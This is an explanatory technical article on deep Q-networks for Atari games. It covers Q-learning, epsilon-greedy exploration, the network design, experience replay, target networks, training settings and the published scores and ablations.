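# Deep Q-networks and recurrent DQN on Atari, and the limits of discrete actions and epsilon-greedy exploration

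## Reinforcement learning, action values and the Atari games

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play video games from the screen images and the score. Researchers at DeepMind, a London AI company, introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), where they trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. A larger version followed in 2015. That same year, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone added memory to the network and called the result a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN). Both networks use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Both can choose only from a short, fixed list of actions, and they rely on acting at random some of the time to discover new behaviour.

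### Agents, rewards and states

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step the agent takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new *state* and returns a *reward*, a single number. For an Atari game, the environment is an emulator (software that imitates the console), the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. One play of the game, from reset to game over, is an *episode*. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

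The agent's aim is a large total reward over time, and most methods count early rewards for more than late ones. The *return* is the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39% of its face value. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of infinity. Atari researchers judge their agents on the plain, undiscounted score but usually train them on the discounted one. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, report that agents generally score better that way, and point out that discounting discourages an agent from putting off scoring.

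The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each such transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

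A single screen image often doesn't meet that requirement. One still frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. A *partially observable* MDP covers such cases by adding a set of *observations* and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation, not the state. Mnih's team recovered an ordinary MDP in theory by treating the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state. There are far too many such sequences to learn about each one separately, so in practice their network received only the last four frames.

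### Action values and the Bellman equation

DQN learns *action values*, also called Q-values. The action value Q∗(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew these values would only have to take the action with the highest value in each state. It would not have to predict what the environment will do next, because the values already include the consequences of each action.

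The difficulty is finding the numbers, and the way in is that the values at one step depend on the values at the next. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The best it can do from there is the highest action value available in s′, discounted by one step. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the *Bellman optimality equation*:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

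Here E is the average over rewards and next states, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in s′. Each state-action pair has one such equation. A computer can solve the whole system for a small MDP whose probabilities are known, but this rarely helps in practice. Sutton and Barto give the example of backgammon, whose rules are fully known but which has about 10²⁰ states, so the solution would take thousands of years of computing.

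### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, needs neither the probabilities nor the full solution. It starts with a table of guesses Q(s, a) and corrects them from experience. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is an average the agent cannot compute, but each step of play supplies one sample of it: the reward that actually came, plus the discounted best guess for the state that actually followed. One sample is noisy, so the method moves the old guess only part of the way towards it:

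Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the *target*, and the whole bracket is the error in the old guess.

In a corridor with three states, 1, 2 and 3, an agent can go left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches state 3. Going right from state 2 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. All guesses start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. If the agent starts in state 1 and goes right twice, the first move changes no guesses, because the reward and the guesses for state 2 are all 0. The second move has a target of 1, because no reward can follow the end of the episode, so Q(2, right) rises from 0 to 0.5.

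In the second episode the agent goes right from state 1 again. The reward is still 0, but the best guess in state 2 is now 0.5:

target = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Q(1, right) ← 0 + 0.5 × (0.45 − 0) = 0.225

The agent now has a reason to go right in state 1 even though that move has never earned a point. If it keeps going right, the two values rise towards their true levels, 0.9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The reward's effect on the values spread back only one step per episode. This hardly matters in a corridor of three states, but in an Atari game thousands of steps can separate an action from the points it earns.

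Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true action values with probability 1 if three conditions hold. The rewards must be bounded. The step sizes for each pair of state and action must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan argue that in a random environment no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker condition than this last one. The theorem doesn't require the agent to learn from experiences in the order they happened, and DQN later used this freedom to train on stored experience.

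### Choosing actions: greedy and epsilon-greedy

The *greedy action* is the one with the highest estimated value in the current state. An agent that always takes it can keep choosing a worse action. If a good action happens to yield a low reward on the first try, its estimate drops below the others and the agent may never try it again.

Sutton and Barto tested a purely greedy learner on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among the same ten actions with noisy rewards. The learner found the best action in only about a third of the problems. Its reward averaged about 1 per step, when the best possible average was about 1.55.

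The usual remedy, which DQN also uses, is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With probability ε (epsilon) the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. Because the random pick can also be the greedy action, with K actions each non-greedy action has probability ε/K and the greedy action has probability 1 − ε + ε/K. On the ten-action problems with ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 1% and 91%, which is why the ε = 0.1 learner never chose the best action more than 91% of the time. A learner with ε = 0.01 improved more slowly but would eventually have overtaken it. Many programs, including DQN, start with a high ε and lower it during training.

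The random part of the rule ignores the estimates, so the second-best action and the worst one get the same probability, ε/K. Since no action's probability ever falls to zero, the rule satisfies Watkins and Dayan's condition in any state the agent keeps returning to. But that guarantee concerns only the infinite long run, and Sutton and Barto warn that such guarantees are little help in judging how well a method works in practice.

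Q-learning copes with random actions because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns the values of one way of acting from data produced by another. At the start of the second episode in the corridor, the agent moves right from state 1 and then, by a random pick, left from state 2. The Q-learning target for the first move is still 0.45, because it uses the best guess in state 2 whatever the agent does there. Sarsa, a related *on-policy* method, would use the value of the action taken, which is 0. Q-learning therefore estimates what greedy play would earn, even while the agent plays epsilon-greedily. Singh and colleagues say this separates exploration from control, at least in concept, since the learning rule stays the same however the agent explores.

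### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of the evidence about DQN comes from one test bed, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built it around an Atari 2600 emulator so that a program could play the console's games through a common interface. ALE is useful because it tests an agent on dozens of different games, designed by people who had no stake in any learning algorithm.

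The emulator produces colour frames 210 pixels high and 160 wide, 60 times a second. The console's working memory is only 128 bytes. Together with the joystick input, those bytes are enough to work out what happens next, so they are nearly a Markov state. The screen is not a Markov state, and some games even draw an object only on every other frame. The 128 bytes can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different patterns, which is too many for a table of action values, even if a game visits only a tiny fraction of them.

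The joystick has nine positions, three on each axis, and the player can press the fire button or not in each one, which gives 9 × 2 = 18 actions. The stick registers direction but not how far the player pushes it. A version of the environment with continuous joystick control came much later. Many games ignore some of the 18 combinations, and for these the ALE offers a smaller "minimal" set. The seven games in the 2013 DQN paper had between 4 and 18 valid actions each.

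Agents normally use *frame skipping*, in which they choose an action and the emulator repeats it for k frames, usually four or five. At four frames per decision, the agent makes 15 decisions per second of play. Running the emulator takes much less computation than choosing an action, so Mnih and colleagues estimate that an agent can play about k times as many games with the same amount of computation. The usual training run of 200 million frames is about 38 days of continuous play, or 50 million decisions.

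Two features of the test bed affect how far its scores can be trusted. The original ALE is deterministic, so the same actions from the start always produce the same game. Later versions add some randomness through "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the previous action instead of taking the new one. The score is also only a proxy for playing well. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can score highest by repeating a loop that gives small rewards, while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game.

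### Human-normalised scores

A good score in one game may be thousands of points and in another 21, so raw scores can't be averaged. Bellemare and colleagues put them on a common scale by subtracting a low reference score and dividing by the distance between a high reference and the low one. The *human-normalised score* takes random play as the low reference and a human player as the high one:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

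If random play scores 200 and the human 1,200, an agent with 700 points gets 50%, and one with 2,200 gets 200%. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative percentage. The percentage has no upper limit, and when the human barely beats random play, small differences in points become large differences in percentage. If the human had scored only 210, the agent with 700 points would get 5,000%. A few games like that can dominate an average.

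### Before DQN

Because a table of action values was infeasible, the first Atari agents used a *linear* method. A programmer defines features of the screen, such as which colours appear in each tile of a grid, and the action value is a sum of those features, weighted by numbers the agent learns. Bellemare and colleagues trained such agents with Sarsa, and the agents beat simple baseline players that did not learn in 40 of 55 games.

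Better features improved the approach considerably. In 2016, after DQN had appeared, Liang, Machado and others published a feature set called Blob-PROST. Machado and colleagues later compared a linear agent using these features with DQN on five games after 50 million frames. The linear agent scored higher in Asterix (4,173 points to 3,501) and slightly higher in Space Invaders, the two were close in Freeway and Seaquest, and DQN scored more than twice as much in Beam Rider. Hand-made features could therefore compete with DQN in at least some games, but people had to design them.

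A neural network can learn its own features, and the idea of using one for Q-learning predates 2013, but it had a poor reputation. Watkins had shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge when anything other than a table stores the values. Updating a table changes one entry, whereas updating a network changes weights that all the values share. Raising the value of an action in one frame therefore also tends to raise the values in the next frame, which is very similar and is used to compute the target. An overestimate can then raise its own target, and the values can grow without limit.

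Mnih and colleagues describe two more problems. Successive frames are nearly identical, but the usual ways of training networks assume independent examples. The data also change as the agent learns. For example, once the agent favours moving left, most new examples come from the left of the screen.

TD-Gammon, the one famous success, learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level with a small neural network. It learned the values of positions rather than actions, and it learned on-policy. Attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the randomness of the dice provided exploration and smoothed out the values. Most of the field went back to linear methods. One exception was neural fitted Q-learning, which worked on simple control tasks but had to go through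 its entire data set at each iteration. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that many master's students who tried them anyway had confirmed this.

Mnih's team kept the Q-learning rule but trained the network on random samples of stored experience. The 2015 version added a second copy of the network, updated less often, to supply the targets.

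## How a deep Q-network learns from screen images

The 2015 DQN takes four recent screens as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) used the same design and settings for 49 Atari games but trained a separate network from scratch on each. DeepMind also released the code, *DQN 3.0*, which specifies several details that the article does not.

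### From the screen to the input

A frame from the emulator has 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. For every pixel and colour, the system first takes the larger of the values in the current frame and the one before it. This makes objects that a game draws only on every other frame, because the console could display only a few at once, appear in every picture.

The system then reduces each pixel's three colour values to a single brightness value, the luminance, and rescales the picture to 84 × 84 pixels, which leaves 7,056 numbers. The height shrinks by a factor of 2.5 and the width by only 1.9, so the picture is slightly squashed vertically.

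The input stacks the last four such pictures to show motion, making a block of 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, who rebuilt the system, point out in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) that these are the last four frames on which the agent chose an action, not the last four frames of the game. The agent chooses an action every four emulator frames, so the oldest and newest pictures are 12 frames apart, or a fifth of a second. Mnih's team reports that stacks of three or five also work. The input lacks anything that left the screen before the oldest picture, and the recurrent version tries to fill that gap.

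### The network

The first three layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, plus a constant (the bias). If the sum is negative, the layer replaces it with zero. A filter in the first layer covers 8 × 8 pixels in all four pictures, so it has 256 weights and one bias. It moves four pixels at a time (its *stride*), which gives it 20 positions across and 20 down.

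| Layer | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| 512 fully connected units | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| One linear output per action (18 actions) | 18 | 9,234 |
| Total | | 1,693,362 |

A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so if it responds to a ball in one corner, it also responds to a ball in the middle. It can also detect movement, for example by giving positive weights to the newest picture and negative weights to the oldest. Each output of the third layer depends on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels. Only the 512-unit layer, which connects to all 3,136 outputs, combines information from the whole screen. It also holds about 95% of the network's parameters.

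The last layer has one output for each action valid in the game. It is linear, with no cut-off at zero, because action values can be negative. Each action adds 513 parameters (512 weights and a bias), so the network for a game with 4 actions has only 7,182 fewer parameters than the network for a game with 18. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, put the network's total at roughly 1.5 million parameters, but the layer sizes give 1.69 million.

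Some earlier networks took the action as part of the input and returned a single value, so the program had to run the network once per action. DQN outputs the values of all actions in one run. This is convenient because Q-learning needs the highest value both to choose the greedy action and to compute the target. Having one output per action also means that the designer has to list every action in advance.

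### The loss and the algorithm

Write θ for the weights of the network in training and θ⁻ for the weights of the target network, an older copy. A stored *transition* (s, a, r, s′) consists of a stack of pictures, the action taken, the reward and the next stack. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

where E averages over transitions drawn uniformly at random from memory. Inside the outer brackets is the familiar Q-learning error, target minus current guess. Gradient descent treats the target as a fixed number and changes the weights in proportion to

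( target − Q(s, a; θ) ) × ∇Q(s, a; θ)

where ∇Q lists how strongly each weight affects the output for action a. In a table, that list is 1 for a single entry and 0 for all the others, and the rule reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Create an empty replay memory with room for N transitions.
2. Give the network random weights θ, and copy them to the target network, so that θ⁻ = θ.
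3. Start an episode and preprocess the first screen.
4. With probability ε choose a random action. Otherwise run the network on the current stack and choose the action with the highest output.
5. Hold the action for four frames, then record the reward and the new screen.
6. Preprocess the new screen, add it to the stack and store the transition in memory, overwriting the oldest one if the memory is full.
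7. Draw a random batch of 32 transitions from memory.
8. Compute a target for each. If the episode ended on that transition, the target is r. Otherwise it is r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻).
9. Take one gradient step on the squared difference between the targets and the network's outputs for the actions taken.
10. Every C steps, copy θ to θ⁻.
11. Return to step 4, or to step 3 if the episode is over.

As written, the published algorithm trains after every decision. The released code first makes 50,000 random decisions without training, then does steps 7 to 9 only after every fourth decision. Roderick and colleagues explain that the random start keeps the network from overfitting to its earliest experiences. Training less often saves a lot of computing time, and they suggest that it may also reduce overfitting.

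### One update in numbers

Suppose the agent moved right and earned a reward of 1, and the target network's highest value for the next stack is 5.0. With γ = 0.99,

target = 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95

If the network being trained gives "right" a value of 5.45, the error is 0.5. The transition contains no outcome for any other action, so *DQN 3.0* sets the errors of all other outputs to zero. In the last layer, only the 513 parameters for "right" change.

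The layers below serve every action, though, and they change as well. A miniature network makes this visible. It has two units in place of the 512, with activations 1 and 2, and no biases in the output layer:

right = 1.45 × 1 + 2.0 × 2 = 5.45

left = 3.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 2 = 5.2

A gradient step with step size 0.05 moves each weight for "right" by 0.05 × 0.5 times the activation it multiplies, to 1.475 and 2.05. The weights for "left" stay where they are. Let the bias of each of the two units stand in for everything further down. Each bias rises by 0.05 × 0.5 times that unit's old weight for "right", which lifts the activations to 1.036 and 2.05. The outputs are now

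right = 1.475 × 1.036 + 2.05 × 2.05 ≈ 5.73

left = 3.2 × 1.036 + 1.0 × 2.05 ≈ 5.37

The value of "left" has gone up by 0.17, although the agent didn't try it. This is often useful, because a screen that is promising for one action tends to be promising for the others. But it can also change which action has the highest value.

Roderick and colleagues give an example of how more accurate value estimates can produce worse play. Two actions are worth 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. Both estimates are wrong, but the agent still picks the better action. After more training the estimates are 2 and 1, which halves the total error but makes the agent pick the worse action. They offer this as one reason a DQN agent can suddenly get much worse during training. Mnih's team dealt with such drops by testing the network at intervals and keeping the weights that scored best.

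### What experience replay cures

Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992, and before DQN, researchers mostly used it to spread rewards back through the value estimates faster. DQN uses it mainly to break up the order of the data, because 32 consecutive transitions would provide little more information than one. A random batch from a full memory of one million transitions is sampled from 18.5 hours of play.

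Replay also keeps the training data from shifting abruptly when the agent changes its behaviour, because new transitions join up to a million older ones in memory. Most of those older transitions come from earlier versions of the network, so the method needs an off-policy rule such as Q-learning.

The third benefit is that the program learns more from each transition. It draws 32 transitions for every 4 it adds, so it uses each one about eight times on average before overwriting it.

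Storing past transitions takes a lot of memory. *DQN 3.0* stores each picture only once, at one byte per pixel, and rebuilds the stacks when it draws a batch, but a million pictures still take about 7 gigabytes. It also draws every stored transition with equal probability, so one in which the agent scored for the first time is no more likely to come up than one in which nothing happened. Each transition is deleted after a million more decisions, however useful it was. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and suggest sampling more often the transitions from which the network can learn most.

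### What the target network cures

The training targets depend on the network's own value estimates, so they shift whenever those estimates change, and experience replay doesn't prevent this. DQN therefore computes the targets with a target network, a copy of the Q-network whose weights are updated only periodically. Between those updates, training is ordinary regression towards fixed targets.

A network with one weight, w, shows how much freezing the target helps. Its value is w in one state and 2w in the next. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is w = 0. If the program trains only on the transition between these two states, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so w grows without limit. If the target is instead frozen when w is 1, w climbs to 1.98 and stays there until the program copies the new weight into the target. It then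 climbs toward 3.92.

The target network greatly slows divergence in this example but doesn't prevent it, because w still nearly doubles once per copy instead of about once every seven updates. If the memory contained transitions that start in the second state, they would meanwhile pull w back towards 0. Mnih's team claims only that the delay makes divergence "much more unlikely", which seems right.

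How long to freeze the targets was long a matter of trial and error. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse the question for Q-learning with a table. They treat each frozen period as one approximate application of the Bellman equation to the whole table. If Eₙ is the largest error in the table at the start of period n, then on average

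Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

where ηₙ is the error left over because the period was too short to average out the noise. Early in training Eₙ is large, and a sloppy approximation still makes progress. Later ηₙ dominates, and only longer periods help. Weissmann and colleagues prove that a constant interval wastes samples, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted. In their better schedule each period is longer than the last by a factor of γ^(−2/3). For γ = 0.99 that is about 0.7% per copy, so the interval doubles roughly every 100 copies.

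The proof assumes that every action in every state has at least some minimum chance of being the next one sampled, which is unrealistic for Atari. But experiments with a small grid world and with a DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, support its conclusion. With short intervals, learning sometimes failed completely. With medium ones it was fast but then stalled, and with long ones it was slow but eventually succeeded. Lengthening the interval during training helped the runs that started with short intervals and did not hurt those that started with long ones.

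Even with frozen targets, a DQN tends to overestimate action values because it computes those targets from the highest of several noisy estimates. If 18 actions are all worth the same and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 17/19, or about 0.89, on average. Van Hasselt and colleagues found overestimates of this kind in all 49 games. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the network being trained to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value.

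*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) showed that deep Q-learning can work without a replay memory or a target network. Its method, PQN, plays many copies of the game in parallel, which supplies varied data without a memory. It also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each layer to a common range. According to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), PQN also replaces the one-step target with a blend of targets that extend further into the future. PQN performs competitively with Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, and trains up to 50 times faster than DQN.

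### The settings, and how long training lasts

Mnih and colleagues report that they trained for 50 million frames, "around 38 days" of play. The two figures agree only if a frame means one decision:

50,000,000 × 4 / 60 = 3,333,333 seconds ≈ 38.6 days

The DQN code trains for 50 million steps and holds each action for four frames, so training covers 200 million emulator frames. Van Hasselt and colleagues, also at DeepMind, give the same figures. Fifty million emulator frames would last only 9.6 days, a quarter as long. Comparisons between DQN and another agent by "frames" can therefore be off by a factor of four. The network receives one update every four steps, or about 12.5 million in total. In van Hasselt's experiments, this took about a week per game on one graphics processor.

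Epsilon falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million "frames", which again means decisions, and then stays at 0.1. The decline takes up only 2% of training, and over the whole run the agent makes about 5.5 million of its 50 million choices at random. The replay memory also holds the last million decisions. According to the article's text, the target network is copied every C updates, but the code copies it every 10,000 decisions, or once per 2,500 updates.

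The discount factor is 0.99 per decision. At 15 decisions a second, a reward 4.6 seconds away has half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away has about 0.01%. Rewards that far off therefore have very little effect on which actions the network learns to choose.

DQN replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one learning rate suits games with very different scores. The network's outputs therefore estimate a discounted count of scoring events, gains minus losses, rather than points. With a discount factor of 0.99, a correct estimate can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent gets the same reward for hitting a target worth 10 points as for one worth 500, so it will take whichever is quicker to hit. An earlier method divided all rewards by the size of the first one the agent earned, which keeps the proportions but relies on that first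 reward being typical.

The other clip limits the error in each update to between −1 and 1. If the network had valued "right" at 3.0 in the worked example, the error would have been 2.95 and the update would have used 1. The loss is a squared error within these limits and works like an absolute error outside them, so one very wrong estimate can't change the weights too much.

The optimiser is a variant of RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. The variant subtracts the square of the average gradient from the average squared gradient before taking the square root. Roderick and colleagues used the standard version and had to cut the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.00005 to get similar results.

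### What changed from 2013

The 2013 version by Mnih and colleagues already had the stack of four pictures, experience replay, batches of 32, clipped rewards and the same epsilon schedule. The main differences are these:

| | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 49 |
| Picture | greyscale, shrunk to 110 × 84, cropped to 84 × 84 | maximum of two frames, luminance, rescaled to 84 × 84 |
| Convolutional filters | 16 and 32 | 32, 64 and 64 |
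| Fully connected units | 256 | 512 |
| Parameters with 18 actions | 0.68 million | 1.69 million |
| Target network | none | copied every 10,000 decisions |
| Training | 10 million frames | 50 million "frames" (decisions) |
| Frames per decision | 4, but 3 in Space Invaders | 4 |

The 2013 paper writes its loss with weights from the previous iteration, but its algorithm computes the targets with the current weights. Its agent looked at every fourth frame except in Space Invaders, where the lasers blink and would never have been visible at that interval. The 2015 system, which combines pairs of frames, chose an action every four frames in every game.

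### How far "raw pixels" holds

The 2013 paper describes DQN's input as "only raw pixels", and the 2015 article says the agent received only "the pixels and the game score". These descriptions are fair as a contrast with earlier Atari agents, which used hand-made features. DQN started with no information about what a ball or an enemy looks like, or which output moves the paddle up.

A deep Q-network's learning from screen images also depends on human design choices. People designed the preprocessing around the Atari console's quirks, and they chose the frame skip and the stack so that motion would be visible at a useful speed. They altered the rewards during training. They also chose the learning settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), all among the 49 in the results. The settings were fixed in advance for the other 44 games,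 so the search can't explain success there. Machado and colleagues recommend excluding the games used for tuning from the test.

The life counter is the most serious exception. In games with several lives, the emulator passes the number left to the training program, which marks the loss of a life as the end of an episode. In the worked update, that would change the target from 5.95 to 1, because the update counts no reward after an episode ends. The agent learns to treat losing a life as losing all future reward, even when the game continues. Mnih and colleagues include the life count in their list of prior knowledge, though they write in the same article that the agent was "privy only to the inputs a human player would have".

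Roderick and colleagues trained agents with and without this loss-of-life signal. In Breakout, the agent with the signal learned much faster early on. The agent without it caught up about halfway through training, but its scores were more erratic. In Seaquest, the agent with the signal stayed well ahead throughout. They think the signal is reasonable, since most people know from the start that losing a life is bad, but they doubt that a real-world robot would get such a clear one.

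Machado and colleagues advise against using information about lost lives because it is game-specific and sometimes makes agents worse. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a version in which the game continues after a lost life but the memory records the loss as an ending. It concluded that scores obtained with life information are not comparable with scores obtained without it.

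## What DQN scored on Atari and what the scores show

### Seven games in 2013

Mnih and colleagues first tested DQN on seven games, with a separate network for each. They compared it with two linear learners, an evolutionary program and a person. One linear learner, listed as Sarsa, is Bellemare and colleagues' agent with whichever of its hand-made feature sets scored best. The other, Contingency, adds features for the parts of the screen that the player controls. The evolutionary program, HyperNEAT, varies whole networks and keeps the ones that score well, without estimating action values. In its stronger version, a hand-written detector supplies the type and position of every object on the screen.

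| Game | Random | Sarsa | Contingency | HyperNEAT | DQN | Human | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 52 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 19 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 106 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 3,616 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 1,720 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
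| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,800 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 920 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The scores for DQN and the linear learners are averages over play with ε = 0.05. HyperNEAT plays a given game the same way every time, so its score comes from its single best episode. The human score is the median after about two hours of playing each game.

DQN beat both linear learners in all seven games and HyperNEAT in six. The exception was Space Invaders, where even DQN's best single episode (1,075 points) fell short of HyperNEAT's. DQN also beat the human in Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

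The last column shows how uneven these results are. For Breakout and Seaquest the sums are

(168 − 1.2) / (31 − 1.2) = 166.8 / 29.8 ≈ 560%

(1,705 − 110) / (28,010 − 110) = 1,595 / 27,900 ≈ 6%

The average over the seven games is 143%, which is above human level, but the median is only 53%. Mnih's team attributed the low scores in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for long-term strategy. That can't be the whole explanation, because two years later a larger DQN, trained for longer and with a target network, scored three to five times as much in all three games without any new way of planning ahead.

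### Forty-nine games in 2015

For the 2015 test, Mnih and colleagues again trained one network per game. Each network then played 30 episodes of up to five minutes with ε = 0.05. Every episode began with a random number of "no-op" (do-nothing) actions, up to 30, so that the episodes didn't all start from the same position. DQN outscored the best earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In 29 games it reached at least 75% of the score of a professional games tester.

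Van Hasselt and colleagues reprint the scores for every game. DQN matched or beat the tester in 23 games, came between 75% and 100% in six, and fell below 75% in the other 20. These are the five best and six worst, with percentages based on the 2015 tester's scores:

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
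| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 57,997 | 598% |
| Robotank | 2.2 | 11.9 | 51.6 | 509% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Asteroids | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 2,672 | 307 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN's highest percentages are due in large part to weak human scores. In Video Pinball the tester beat random play by only about 1,000 points, and in Boxing by about four. The average over all 49 games is 241%, but without the top three games it is about 136%. The median, 93.5%, is a better guide to how DQN did in a typical game.

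DQN scored poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, a hard-exploration game in which random play almost never finds the first reward. It also scored poorly on Ms. Pac-Man, even though a player there scores all the time by eating dots. One likely cause of the low Ms. Pac-Man score is reward clipping, which makes a ghost worth no more to the agent than a dot.

DQN clipped rewards in every game, although clipping greatly lowers the score in some games and raises it in others. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) removed clipping from Double DQN and rescaled the targets during training, so that the agent could learn from the real points. The score rose from 5,409 to 49,066 in Centipede, but fell from 31,700 to 8,220 in Battle Zone and from 5,809 to 775 in Chopper Command.

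### The tunnel in Breakout

The best-known strategy DQN learned is in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The agent digs a tunnel through one side of the wall and sends the ball through it. The ball then bounces behind the wall and removes many bricks without the paddle having to hit it again.

The network's value estimates rise as the tunnel nears completion. In an example that Mnih and colleagues plot, the estimate is about 17 while the agent is still clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball breaks through, and over 23 afterwards. Clipping makes each brick count as 1, so the agent's reward comes from hitting many bricks quickly, not from the extra points that the higher rows are worth in the real game.

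In Pong, the estimated values also differ between actions when the choice matters. When the ball is still far away, every action has an estimated value of about 0.7. As the ball gets close and the paddle has to move up to meet it, the estimate for "down" falls to −0.9, close to the reward of −1 for missing.

These examples show that the network had learned to anticipate rewards some way ahead, but not that it had mastered Breakout. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's own summary of the work, cites the tunnel as a strategy that allowed DQN to reach the maximum attainable score. But DQN's average was 401, and later agents have scored more than twice that.

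### What replay, the target network and convolution contributed

Mnih and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each one mattered. They trained every version for 10 million frames, a fifth of the full run, at three learning rates, and reported the best average score. In the last column below, a single linear layer replaces the convolutional network, but replay and the target network remain.

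| Game | Full DQN | No target network | No replay | Neither | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 | 62 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 | 2,347 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 | 657 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 | 301 |

Removing replay lowered DQN's score more than removing the target network in four of the five games. In Breakout, the score fell by 97% without replay and by 24% without the target network. In Seaquest, removing the target network lowered the score slightly more than removing replay. Removing both lowered the score the most in every game.

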